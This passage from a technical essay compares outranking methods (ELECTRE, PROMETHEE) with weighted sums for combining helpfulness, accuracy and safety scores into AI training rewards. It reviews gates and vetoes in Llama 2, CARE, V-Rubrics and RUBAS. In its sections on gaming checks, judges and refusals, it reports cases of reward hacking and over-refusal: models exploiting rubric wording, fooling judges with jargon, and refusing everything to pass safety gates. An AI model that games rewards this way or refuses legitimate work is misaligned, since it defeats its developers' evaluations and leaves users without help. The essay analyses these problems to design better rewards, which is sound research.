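Q outranks R, and P is incomparable with both, because neither claim holds in either of its pairs.

The veto stops P from outranking Q, but it doesn't make Q outrank P. In ELECTRE I's shortlist, called the kernel, no option outranks another, and each option left out is outranked by at least one option in it. Here the kernel is P and Q, so it includes P, the least safe response, and leaves out R, the safest. A committee that added the veto to eliminate P probably wouldn't expect this result.

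The weights and s together prevent Q from outranking P. Helpfulness and accuracy together reach 0.7, as do helpfulness and safety, but accuracy and safety reach only 0.5. No outranking claim can succeed without helpfulness, so in practice any loss on helpfulness acts as a veto. Accuracy and safety have equal power despite their different weights, since either can form a majority with helpfulness. Bouyssou notes more generally in *Outranking Methods* that the exact weights in ELECTRE I don't matter as long as the same combinations of criteria win.

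This kind of veto also depends on the gap between two options, not on how bad either one is. A response that scores 20 on safety can outrank one that scores 55, because the gap is only 35, but a response that scores 55 can't outrank one that scores 100, because the gap is 45, even if the developers consider 55 acceptable.

### Degrees of credibility

ELECTRE III replaces the all-or-nothing verdict with a credibility between 0 and 1. Discordance now grows with the size of the loss. It is 0 up to the preference threshold, 1 beyond the veto threshold, and in between

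dⱼ(a, b) = (loss − pⱼ) / (vⱼ − pⱼ)

Credibility starts from concordance, and each criterion whose discordance is greater than the concordance then reduces it:

σ(a, b) = c(a, b) × Π (1 − dⱼ) / (1 − c(a, b))

The product covers only those strongly objecting criteria. If there are none, credibility equals concordance. If any discordance is 1, credibility is 0.

Suppose safety has a preference threshold of 20 and a veto threshold of 65. P scores 60 points below Q on safety, so its discordance is (60 − 20)/(65 − 20), or 0.89. The concordance is still 0.8, so the credibility of P over Q is 0.8 × 0.11/0.2, or about 0.44.

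Credibility still changes abruptly, though this seems gentler than a hard veto. Discordance doesn't exceed 0.8 until the loss passes 56 points, so P could be 56 points less safe than Q and keep a credibility of 0.8. Over the next nine points, credibility falls to 0. An analyst who requires a credibility of 0.7 would get almost the same results from a hard veto at 57. When concordance is lower, credibility starts to fall at a smaller loss, such as 42.5 points for a concordance of 0.5.

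In *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, Roy (1991) defends the straight lines in these formulas because they are simple, and says any other shape would be just as arbitrary.

ELECTRE III turns credibilities into a ranking by building one order from the top down and another from the bottom up. It keeps only what the two orders have in common, so some options can remain incomparable.

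### Sorting against fixed profiles

ELECTRE TRI assigns options to ordered classes instead of ranking them. One of its predecessors helped a bank decide which firms should get loans. Analysts describe the boundary between neighboring classes as an imaginary option, called a profile, and compare each real option with the profiles. The claim that one is at least as good as the other holds if its credibility, calculated as in ELECTRE III, reaches a cutting level λ, which *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) puts between 0.5 and 1.

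Suppose developers want to sort responses into "reject", "revise" and "accept". They set the lower boundary at 40 for helpfulness and 50 for accuracy and safety, and the upper boundary at 65 for helpfulness and 70 for accuracy and safety. To keep the arithmetic simple, they use a hard safety veto of 40 and a cutting level of 0.7.

The pessimistic rule gives each response the highest class whose lower boundary it outranks. Q beats the upper boundary on everything and goes into "accept". R beats it only on safety and ties on accuracy, so its concordance is 0.5 and it goes into "revise". P has a concordance of 0.8 over the upper boundary but falls 50 points short on safety, so the veto keeps it out of "accept". P is 30 points below the lower boundary on safety, too few to trigger the veto, so it also goes into "revise".

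The optimistic rule instead gives each response the lowest class whose upper boundary is clearly preferred to it. Q and R stay in the same classes. P moves to "accept", because the upper boundary is better than P only on safety and so doesn't outrank it. The two rules disagree whenever an option is incomparable with a boundary, so analysts can use disagreements to find the options that need a closer look.

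Under the pessimistic rule, the veto is now a fixed limit, so no response that scores below 30 on safety can reach "accept". Adding or removing a response can't change another's class, so ELECTRE TRI avoids the ranking irregularities that Wang and Triantaphyllou found in ELECTRE II and III. But the result depends on which rule the analysts choose, and the optimistic rule would accept P despite the veto.

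### PROMETHEE's net flows

PROMETHEE, which the Belgian researcher Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also compares options in pairs, but it always produces a complete ranking if the analysts want one. On each criterion, a preference function turns a's lead over b into a number Pⱼ from 0 to 1. In a common version, this number is 0 up to the indifference threshold, 1 beyond the preference threshold, and rises in a straight line in between. The overall preference for a over b is

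π(a, b) = Σ wⱼPⱼ(a, b)

An option's positive flow is its average preference over the other options, and its negative flow is their average preference over it. The net flow is the positive flow minus the negative one. With an indifference threshold of 0 and a preference threshold of 20 on every criterion, the three responses get these flows:

| Response | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
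|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.76 | 0.20 | +0.56 |
| Q | 0.26 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.56 | −0.41 |

P wins easily. Standard PROMETHEE has no veto, and in this example it penalizes a very large loss even less than the weighted sum does. Once P is 20 points less safe than another response, widening the gap has no further effect. If P's safety score fell from 20 to 0, its additive score would drop by four points, but its net flow would stay the same.

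PROMETHEE ranks options exactly as a weighted sum does when the indifference threshold is 0 and no difference exceeds the preference threshold. Each Pⱼ is then the lead divided by pⱼ, so ranking by net flow is the same as ranking by Σ wⱼgⱼ/pⱼ, where gⱼ is an option's score on criterion j. PROMETHEE therefore departs from a weighted sum only to the extent that its thresholds set small differences to zero or cap large ones.

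### Comparisons with a sum in health and environmental cases

*Prioritizing the Potential Applications of Mobile-Health in the Iranian Health System* ranked eight kinds of app with several methods. Both the weighted sum and ELECTRE I put apps that give physicians access to patients' health information first. The weighted sum put apps that support medical decisions second and apps that record vital signs third, while ELECTRE I moved the vital-signs apps up to second. This modest change could matter to a ministry with money for only two kinds of app. The weighted sum gave all eight kinds different ranks, while ELECTRE I used only six ranks because some kinds were tied.

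The London cancer appraisal better illustrates why the methods disagree. Angelis and colleagues' additive score put cetuximab ahead of panitumumab, 45.7 to 42.3. Suppose we treat the same weights as votes, although the participants set them as exchange rates and a real ELECTRE study would have to ask for new ones. If every difference counts, however small, panitumumab has a concordance of 0.66 over cetuximab, and cetuximab has 0.47 over panitumumab. If outranking requires a concordance of at least 0.65, panitumumab outranks cetuximab, reversing the order given by the additive score.

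Much of panitumumab's support comes from overall survival, which has 29% of the weight, but its lead there is only 4.5 points, or about 12 days of life. If the analysts set an indifference threshold that ignores differences of up to five points, cetuximab's concordance rises to 0.81 and panitumumab's stays at 0.66. Cetuximab then wins if the required concordance is 0.7, and the two drugs tie if it is 0.65. Without an indifference threshold, an outranking method counts a lead of 12 days as much as a lead of a year, which a weighted sum would never do.

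The change is larger in the nuclear waste decision. The U.S. Department of Energy's weighted sum ranked Hanford last because it was so expensive, although it did the least harm. The settings below are invented, not the department's. Harm gets 70% of the votes and cost gets 30%, in line with guidelines that treated cost as a minor consideration. The indifference threshold is $20 million for harm and $1 billion for cost, and any larger difference counts as a full preference. The concordance level is 0.7, and a cost difference of more than $5 billion triggers a veto.

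| Site | Rank by weighted sum | Rank by outranking |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 1 | 1 |
| Richton Dome | 2 | 3 (tie) |
| Deaf Smith County | 3 | 3 (tie) |
| Davis Canyon | 4 | 5 |
| Hanford | 5 | 2 |

Hanford rises from fifth to second, and the top of the ranking now resembles the department's actual shortlist of Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Deaf Smith County. These settings were chosen with the shortlist already known, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the shortlist was right. Other settings change Hanford's position. Without any thresholds, it outranks every other site. With the cost veto at $2.5 billion, Yucca Mountain outranks Hanford, and Hanford is incomparable with the rest.

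Changes this large may be uncommon. *ELECTRE III and IV decision aids in an environmental problem* used the two methods to choose waste management systems in two Finnish cases and tested them on random problems. The results generally didn't differ substantially from those of traditional value functions. *Comparing multicriteria methods in the context of environmental problems*, another Finnish study, compared ELECTRE III and PROMETHEE with SMART, which adds up weighted scores. PROMETHEE's results were close to SMART's when the value functions were straight lines, and ELECTRE III's were too in many cases. But the best options could differ greatly in a particular problem, so the study recommends using several methods where possible.

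### How analysts set thresholds

Indifference and preference thresholds partly reflect the quality of the data. Roy recommends setting the thresholds according to how imprecise and uncertain the scores are. If a judge model's safety scores for the same response vary by five points between readings, an indifference threshold of about five would make sense.

A veto threshold is more of a value judgment. Bouyssou describes how to find one by asking about imaginary options. For safety, the analyst could ask developers to compare two responses. The first is better on helpfulness and accuracy but scores 0 on safety, and the second scores 100 on safety. If the developers accept that the first is at least as good, safety needs no veto. If they don't, the analyst raises the first response's safety score until they do. If that happens at 60, they have accepted a gap of 40 points, so the veto threshold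 should be slightly more than 40.

Bouyssou adds that analysts should check whether the acceptable gap depends on where it falls on the scale. Developers might accept a fall from 100 to 60 but not from 60 to 20. In that case the veto threshold should vary along the scale, which ELECTRE methods allow.

Roy also suggests ranking the criteria once by weight and once by how tight their vetoes are, then comparing the two rankings. They can differ, since a minor criterion may still deserve a tight veto, but someone should be able to explain any difference.

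Some studies use much simpler rules. *Graph-Theoretic Measures for Interpretable Multicriteria Decision Making in Emergency Department Layout Optimization* (2025) used ELECTRE III to choose between hospital floor plans. It set the thresholds on every criterion as percentages of the score, with at most 15% for indifference, 30% for preference and 50% for a veto. This is easy to apply but assumes that losing half the score is equally unacceptable on every criterion. *A multiple criteria methodology for priority based portfolio selection* (2018) set veto thresholds with its participants and reports that this was easy. The participants were less sure about the weights, and produced a second set after changing their minds about the order of some criteria.

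Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, warns that people asked directly for such numbers may give arbitrary ones, because they can't be expected to understand what each number does in the model. She recommends asking them to classify concrete examples instead, and develops procedures that infer from their answers which combinations of criteria are enough for a good rating. Her procedures cover a simplified model with two classes and no vetoes, and she considers the number and difficulty of the questions the main obstacle even there.

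The choice of settings can matter a great deal. These are the results for P, Q and R when one setting changes at a time:

| Setting | P and Q | P and R | Q and R | ELECTRE I shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (level 0.7, safety veto 40) | Incomparable | Incomparable | Q is better | P, Q |
| Safety veto 65 | P is better | Incomparable | Q is better | P, R |
| Safety veto 75 | P is better | P is better | Q is better | P |
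| Concordance level 0.85 | Incomparable | Incomparable | Incomparable | P, Q, R |
| Differences up to 10 ignored | Incomparable | Incomparable | Equally good | P, Q, R |

The second row has the strangest result, a shortlist of the two most lopsided responses without the balanced one. P outranks Q, so Q is off the shortlist. Only Q outranks R, so removing Q lets R on.

Roy handles this sensitivity by varying the settings systematically. Analysts start with the middle of each plausible range, then try combinations of extreme values, and recommend only what holds under all of these settings. In the table, P is always on the shortlist, so that conclusion is robust. It is also the conclusion that developers worried about safety would like least. To remove P, they would have to change the weights or the concordance level so that safety could help Q defeat it.

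### Arbitrary thresholds, cycles and gaps

Critics say that thresholds are arbitrary, and Figueira, Mousseau and Roy agree that they have no true values. Figueira, Greco and colleagues describe weights and veto thresholds as numbers that analysts and decision-makers construct together to explore a decision, not to discover preferences that already exist. Roy adds that leaving out an indifference threshold means setting it to 0, which is usually more arbitrary than a rough estimate. This is a good reply for indifference thresholds, which evidence about measurement error can help set, but a weaker one for veto thresholds, where a small change can reverse a result and no measurement can settle the right value.

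A second objection is that outranking can go in circles. Suppose three responses have these scores, and each criterion has a third of the votes:

| Response | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Y | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Z | 70 | 90 | 80 |

At a concordance level of 0.65, X outranks Y, Y outranks Z and Z outranks X, each by two criteria to one. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Figueira, Greco and colleagues cite a calculation that the paradox has a 50% chance of occurring with 25 voters and 11 candidates. They argue that cycles are a weakness only to someone who already assumes that preferences must form a consistent order. The cycle does little harm here because the three responses have the same additive score, so calling them equal seems fair. ELECTRE I treats the options in a cycle as equally good, but Figueira, Mousseau and Roy concede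 that this is open to criticism. Raising the concordance level to 0.7 removes the cycle and leaves all three responses incomparable.

The third objection is that outranking methods often fail to produce a complete ranking. Defenders reply that incomparability is useful information. The additive score puts P ahead of Q by 5.0 points and Q ahead of R by 4.5, so the two comparisons look alike. But Q scores only 10 points lower than R on safety, while P scores 60 points lower than Q. ELECTRE ranks Q above R but treats P and Q as incomparable, and a committee would probably want to know about that difference.

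However, the committee can't tell from the label why two options are incomparable. Roy defines incomparability as hesitation between opposite preferences and lists several sources: the decision-maker may be torn or only vaguely defined, the analyst may not know the decision-maker's preferences, or the scores may be imprecise. More data would help with imprecise scores but not with a real conflict of values. In the table of settings, Q and R also become incomparable when the concordance level rises to 0.85, even though they differ by no more than 10 points on any criterion.

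Some applications, such as training algorithms, require a number for every option. Figueira, Greco and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no outranking method could yet assign scores convincingly, and advised people who need scores to use a different kind of method. *ELECTRE-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2019) proposed a partial solution. Analysts score sets of reference options, then use outranking to place each new option among them. The method gives each new option a range of scores because the researchers consider a single score too fragile.

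## Vetoes, gates and floors tested in AI rewards

Training algorithms need one number for each response, which outranking methods struggle to supply. Developers who want to limit compensation have mostly kept the sum and added a gate, a rule that cancels or caps the reward when a response fails a stated condition. The simplest version is

R = m × Σ wᵢvᵢ

where m is 0 if the response fails the condition and 1 if it passes. ELECTRE's veto depends on the gap between two options, whereas this kind of gate holds every response to a fixed standard.

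Suppose the gate cancels the reward of any response that scores below 50 on safety. P gets 0, while Q keeps its 73.5 and R its 69.0. GRPO then gives P an advantage of −1.41, Q +0.77 and R +0.64, so training discourages the response that it encouraged most under the plain sum. However, the gate also leaves Q and R with almost the same advantage. The gap between them shrinks from 1.16 under the plain sum to 0.13, because P's zero spreads the rewards out and makes Q's 4.5-point lead over R count for less.

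### The safety cutoff in Llama 2

Meta used a rule of this kind in 2023. It had trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each with scores from 0 to 1. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining them:

- if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score
- otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score

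On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. The tags partly made up for these misses, because the safety score determined the whole reward on prompts tagged as risky.

The rule only changes which score becomes the reward, so it can rank a response that fails the safety check above one that passes, which a strict veto would never do. Suppose two responses answer an untagged prompt. One has a safety score of 0.12, so its reward is 0.12. The other is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05, so its reward is 0.05 and the unsafe response ranks higher. Meta then transformed and rescaled the rewards, which doesn't change their order.

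Successive versions of the model improved on both safety and helpfulness. They also differed in training data and method, so we can't tell how much the cutoff helped.

### Lexical ordering

A lexical ordering ranks responses by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Exact ties are rare on a 100-point scale, so if safety came first, helpfulness would hardly ever matter. R would beat Q because it scores ten points higher on safety.

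A more practical version puts a floor under the first value and moves on to the others once a response reaches it. With a safety floor of 50, the reward could be

- safety, if safety is below 50
- 50 + 0.625 × helpfulness + 0.375 × accuracy, otherwise

P gets 20, Q gets 121.9 and R gets 113.8. Every response that reaches the floor outscores every response that doesn't, which fixes the problem with Meta's rule. Below the floor, safer responses also score higher, whereas the simple gate gives them all 0. Developers could add more than 50 points for reaching the floor, but differences among the responses that pass would then have less effect on GRPO training.

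The drawback is that safety above the floor adds nothing to the reward. A response that scores 51 on safety does as well as one that scores 100, unless the developers also give safety some weight in the second formula.

### Essential criteria before additional ones

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a similar idea to rubrics. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text, to answer questions about pictures, charts and documents. Each question has its own rubric, with some criteria labeled essential and others additional. A criterion scores from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores multiplied by a mask. The mask is 0 if

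- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1

Otherwise it is 1. A second mask cancels the reward of responses that get stuck in repetition or mix languages.

This rule is only partly lexical, because a response can pass with one essential criterion half met and then make up for the missing half on additional criteria. It also gives odd results for criteria scored on a continuous scale, such as how closely a response reproduces the text in an image. A response that scores 0.98 on each of two essential criteria gets nothing, while one that scores 1 and 0.5 keeps its points.

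Yu and colleagues also rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying the mask, so whether a response passes can depend on the other responses. Suppose a response scores 0.6 on an essential criterion, the best response in its group scores 1, and the pass mark used in the rescaling is 0.5. If the worst response scores 0.55, the 0.6 becomes 0.56 and passes. If the worst scores 0.3, the 0.6 becomes 0.43 and the response loses its whole reward. This resembles a rank reversal, because the score of a bad response affects whether a mediocre one passes.

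On 15 benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 73.5. Training that rewarded only correct final answers raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and the new method raised it by a further 0.8 to 1.7 points. Besides using the mask, the new method gave credit for intermediate steps, checked some criteria with a program instead of a judge, rescaled the scores and used a specially trained judge. The experiment didn't test the mask separately, so we can't tell whether it contributed to the gain.

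### Checks against gaming

The clearest test of a gate is *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the response seems to have exploited the wording of a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a check against the trick. For example, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required a script, and the model returned Python code. The judge added a check that the script was for a broadcast or announcement.

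The reward is the share of criteria the response meets, multiplied by the result of every such check:

R = (share of criteria met) × Π sₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if the response passes check k and 0 if it fails, so one failure cancels the whole reward. The researchers also trained a model with the same kind of checks but averaged them with the other criteria. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on three tests of open-ended requests and instruction following:

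| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| With checks, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| With checks, as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Turning the checks into vetoes added 1.9, 2.1 and 1.0 points. These gains are small, and the table gives no margin of error, but they are the best available estimate of what a gate adds by itself.

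Most of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard came from what the judge does when it finds no trick, rather than from the veto. In that case, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the response and the reference answer into a new criterion. A model trained with this step alone scored 9.3. The veto doesn't explain the method's stability either. With the ordinary rubric, the model's win rate against the reference answers peaked at around step 100 of 300 and then fell, but it stayed fairly steady in both versions with checks.

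### Confirmed errors and strict criteria

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, also trained a model to answer questions about images. Half of the reward is for the final answer and half for meeting a rubric, but the rubric also lists pitfalls, such as describing something that isn't in the image. In simplified form, the reward is

R = m × (0.5 × answer + 0.5 × rubric score)

where m is 0 if the judge confirms that the response fell into a pitfall.

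This veto doesn't match the rubric's labels. The model that wrote the rubrics had instructions to call a criterion essential if a response that violates it is useless, and to give pitfalls a weight of only −1 or −2. Yet a response that fails an essential criterion loses only that criterion's share of the rubric score, while a response with a confirmed pitfall loses everything, whatever the pitfall's weight.

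The average score across four general and academic benchmarks was 66.25 with a reward for the final answer alone and 67.74 with the rubric added. It rose to 68.04 when the researchers also assigned credit to specific parts of each response. None of these comparisons removes the veto. The run with only the final-answer reward used batches of 480 examples instead of 192, which may account for some of the difference.

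A gate can also cancel only part of a reward. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that use software tools and scored them from −1 to 1 on each of four dimensions: choice of tools, the information passed to the tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. If a model breaks a strict criterion, the dimension containing that criterion gets a penalty score, but the reward is still a weighted average of the four dimensions.

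Compensation between dimensions therefore continues. On tasks that are legitimate but risky, the weights are 2.5 for choice of tools, 2.0 for information passed to tools, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. Suppose the penalty score is −1. A model that breaks a strict rule about tools and does everything else perfectly gets

(−2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.41

On harmless tasks, helpfulness has a weight of 3.0 and the other dimensions have 0.5 each, so an AI that broke a strict rule about the information it passes to tools would still get a reward of 0.78.

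The method reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. The best alternative, a set of all-or-nothing gates, scored 24.2%. For a harmful request, it gave a reward of 1 only if the model finished its response, refused and called no tools. With Qwen3-14B the gap was much smaller, 24.8% against 26.4%. These results favor a detailed rubric over a few coarse gates. However, the researchers tested removing whole dimensions but not the penalty for strict criteria, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

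### Limits on an average

The rules above act on one response at a time. Developers can instead limit a model's average harm. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then look for a model with

the highest average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ d

A common way to keep average harm within a limit d is to reward helpfulness − λ × harm, raising λ while average harm is above d and lowering it while average harm is below. At any moment this reward is an ordinary weighted sum, and the limit only determines the weight λ. Related methods set a minimum average for each of several values and search for weights that achieve all the minimums.

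A limit on the average harm score can permit a severely harmful response. If 99 responses have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 100, the average is 1, the same as for 100 responses that each do a trivial harm of 1. A limit of 1 permits both. If harmless responses can score below zero, they can also offset harmful ones, since 99 responses at −1 cancel out one at 99. A gate would cancel the reward for the one severe response and leave the rewards for the other 99 unchanged.

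But a gate doesn't set a maximum rate of violations. Developers could set one by scoring each response 1 if it contains a severe violation and 0 if it doesn't, then limiting the average score to 1 in 10,000. Mild harms would no longer count as violations, and good responses couldn't offset bad ones. However, if a training step uses 100 prompts with ten responses each, a model exactly at the limit produces a violation about once every ten steps, which gives the algorithm little evidence of whether the model meets the limit. Rare violations weaken a gate too, because it can only cancel rewards for violations that occur during training.

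### False vetoes

Under a weighted sum, a judge's mistake on one criterion costs a response only that criterion's points. Under a veto, it costs the whole reward, and the risk grows with the number of vetoes. If a good response faces ten vetoes and each has an independent 3% chance of being triggered by mistake, the chance that at least one goes off is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%

The figure is lower if the mistakes tend to happen on the same responses.

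Random false vetoes mainly slow learning down. If two good responses deserve rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, and each has a 26% chance of a false veto, the worse response gets the higher reward about 19% of the time, but the better one still gets more on average. Systematic false vetoes are more serious, because the model learns to avoid whatever triggers them. Loye and colleagues' instructions for generating rubrics warn against banning a word like "drugs", since a safe refusal might contain it. In Tian and colleagues' method, the judge receives the text of each criterion but not the image, so a pitfall criterion that misdescribes the image could veto every correct answer to that question.

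Judges make enough mistakes for false vetoes to matter. The specially trained judge that Yu and colleagues used got 95.0% of individual criteria right, but it got every criterion right on only 87.3% of responses, even though each response had only about three. Independent errors would have given about 85%, so the mistakes were slightly concentrated in the same responses. Some mistakes would not cause a false veto, because they favored the response or concerned additional criteria.

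Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that vetoes can do harm. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about gaming when it had a reference answer, but with 67.1% when it didn't. Training with vetoes from the less reliable judge lowered the InfoBench score to 77.4 and the FollowBench score to 59.3, both below the scores from the ordinary rubric, although the Arena-Hard score was still higher at 4.4. The researchers acknowledge that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint. But they didn't try averaging the unreliable checks, so the checks might have done some of this damage without a veto.

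Sometimes the best remedy is to leave out the gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a criterion to every checklist and counted it toward the weighted reward, but failing it didn't cancel credit for the other criteria. A mistaken verdict on it therefore couldn't wipe out the whole reward.

Developers can also check the rubric before training. When Yu and colleagues have a trustworthy reference answer, they ask the model that writes the rubric to confirm that the answer meets every essential criterion. If the answer fails one, that criterion is probably wrong. They also have several models draft each rubric and keep only the items that most of them agree on. Training the judge helped too. The untrained judge got every criterion right on only 51.9% of responses.

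A third remedy is to require clearer evidence of a violation. Tian and colleagues don't count a failed call to the judge as a confirmed pitfall. This prevents technical faults from triggering vetoes of good answers, but a response with a real error also avoids a veto if the call fails.

Lv and colleagues also compared their soft gates, which reduce credit without canceling it, with hard ones. The soft gates removed 96.5% of the undeserved credit that a plain sum gave, kept more of the deserved credit than hard gates did, and led to better scores. This supports using soft gates where one criterion depends on another. The evidence is weaker for softening a safety veto, because developers may want a violation to lose all credit.

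### Groups with no signal

If a gate cancels the reward of every response in a GRPO group, the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if some responses came much closer to passing than others. If each response passes independently with probability p, all n responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of eight, this is 43% if p is 10%, and 92% if p is 1%.

Before training the model in *V-Rubrics*, Tian and colleagues had it answer each question eight times. All eight answers were wrong on 18,121 of the 50,248 questions they kept, or 36%. A gate that required a correct answer would have left many of these questions with no signal, at least at first. The researchers add the rubric score to the answer score, so a wrong answer can still earn credit for reading the image correctly, as long as it avoids the pitfalls.

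Filtering the questions solves only part of the problem. Yu and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of eight responses got no credit on an essential criterion, so that the mask would have something to cancel. This removed questions that were too easy and, on one dataset, lowered the untrained model's average rubric score from 0.82 to 0.42. But the filter doesn't remove questions on which every response fails, and it probably makes them more common by making the data harder.

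Verma used a smoother gate for the search agent that had collected points for good behavior while giving wrong answers. The points for behavior are multiplied by

f × σ(f), where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

Here f measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer keeps none of the points for good behavior, a half-right one keeps 31%, and a fully correct one keeps 73%. Verma recommends this partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but algorithms like GRPO don't need to differentiate the reward. The practical advantage is that partly correct answers earn partial credit. Verma also warns that on a very hard task, where nearly every answer scores 0, gating too aggressively leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

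A lexical reward with a floor avoids this problem when the failing criterion has a graded score. If three responses score 10, 20 and 40 on safety, the simple gate gives them all 0, while the lexical reward still pushes the model toward the safest one.

### Responses that just clear the bar

A gate gives a large reward for crossing the cutoff, but rewards further improvement only through the criterion's ordinary weight. With the safety gate at 50, a version of P that raised its safety score from 20 to 50 and changed nothing else would earn 84.5, 11 points more than Q. Training would therefore favor very helpful responses that are barely safe enough. If the judge is noisy, the model would learn to leave some margin. When the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, a response whose true score is 50 passes half the time, and one at 60 passes about 98% of the time.

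Models can also pass a gate by misleading the judge. Yu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 faulty responses. The judge wrongly passed 11.5% of those that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and 18.0% of those designed to win undeserved credit, for example by replacing the answer with impressive jargon. Without the programs that check extracted answers, the rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%. Requiring several essential criteria helps against a response that fails all of them, because the judge would have to be wrong about each one, but a response that fails only one can pass through a single mistaken verdict.

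Fixed rules may also stop working as training continues. Li and colleagues added two general criteria to discourage gaming to an ordinary rubric, and the model's win rate began to fall after about step 220. These criteria weren't vetoes, so this is only indirect evidence about gates. The researchers' remedy is to keep writing new checks as new forms of gaming appear, which requires a judge to compare responses throughout training.

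Developers also have to choose failure scores carefully. In *RUBAS*, a response that runs out of space before finishing gets −0.5, while one that finishes but fails every criterion gets −1. A model therefore gets a higher reward for never finishing a response that would fail every criterion. Yu and colleagues avoid this incentive by giving overlong responses 0, the lowest reward possible in their system.

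### Refusals that pass every safety gate

The easiest way to pass a safety gate is often to refuse. With the weights used for P, Q and R, a refusal that scores 100 on safety and 0 on everything else gets a reward of 20. That is far less than Q or R gets, but if the other three responses in the group are like P, and the gate has set their rewards to zero, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the refusal would get the same advantage with a reward of 1, so a model can learn to refuse even when the reward for refusing is small.

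Meta's rule had a similar weakness on tagged prompts, where helpfulness didn't count and a refusal could score as high as a safe, useful answer. The incentive to refuse was stronger in the all-or-nothing reward that Loye and colleagues used for comparison. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful, so a model that always refused and never used a tool would earn the full reward on 85% of all tasks.

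After training with the gates, Qwen3-8B kept most of its ability to use tools, scoring 80.8 compared with 83.7 before, but GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 68.4 to 0. GLM-4.7-Flash failed in the same way when the researchers repeated the training with two other random seeds and when they replaced the gates with a single verdict from a safety model. They count a model as failed if it mostly repeats itself or stops calling tools, so these failures may not have been refusals.

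One remedy is to include tasks on which a refusal earns nothing. The same all-or-nothing reward did this on its harmless and risky-but-legitimate tasks, where the model had to use a tool to earn anything. This may be why the Qwen models didn't refuse everything. Rewarding helpfulness also helps, though perhaps only slightly. When Loye and colleagues removed the helpfulness dimension from their own method, the tool-use score fell from 79.5 to 77.4 and safety improved slightly.

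Developers can also grade how a model refuses. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an OpenAI method in which a language model scores responses against detailed rules, such as one that refusals shouldn't be judgmental. A curt or preachy refusal then gets a lower reward than a polite one, but this doesn't by itself stop a model from refusing too often.

A floor on helpfulness would do more. If responses also had to score at least 40 on helpfulness, the refusal in the example would get 0. But a refusal is the right response to a request for help with poisoning someone, and the floor would give that refusal 0 too. Developers would have to sort the prompts first, as Meta did with its tags, and the model would still learn to refuse legitimate questions that they had misclassified as harmful.

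## Which outranking designs could serve as a reward or a release gate

A safety veto can stop P from outranking Q, which is what developers worried about safety would want. It is harder to turn that verdict into a reward:

- Reward-based training, including GRPO, needs a number for every response.
- An outranking relation can leave two responses incomparable, and it can go in circles.
- So any number that developers derive from the relation must either rank responses that the relation leaves unranked or depend on which responses they compared.

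Treating incomparable responses as equal doesn't help. With the earlier settings (a concordance level of 0.7 and a safety veto of 40), Q outranks R, and P is incomparable with both. Q's reward must be higher than R's, so P's reward can't equal both.

ELECTRE-Score gives each response a range of scores, which can express incomparability. The range runs from the score of the highest-scoring reference option that the response beats to the score of the lowest-scoring one that beats it. Suppose the references, listed as (helpfulness, accuracy, safety), are (0, 0, 0), (40, 50, 50), (65, 70, 70) and (100, 100, 100), with scores of 0, 40, 70 and 100. R's range is then 40 to 70, and Q's is 70 to 100. P's range is 40 to 100 because P is incomparable with the third reference. Figueira and colleagues point out that a range doesn't depend on the other options being scored. But GRPO would need a single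 number from each range, and using the midpoints (70 for P, 85 for Q and 55 for R) would rank P above R, even though R is the safest response.

The second premise is true when developers compare responses with each other, but it doesn't apply when they compare each response only with fixed profiles. As Ersek Uyanık explains, the resulting classes are always ordered, so cycles and gaps can't occur.

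### Training on pairs

The first premise also has an apparent exception, because developers who train on pairs of responses could leave out the incomparable pairs. They could then fit a reward model to the remaining pairs, or use those pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

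With only P, Q and R, the single usable pair is Q over R. P never appears in the training data, so the veto doesn't discourage responses like it.

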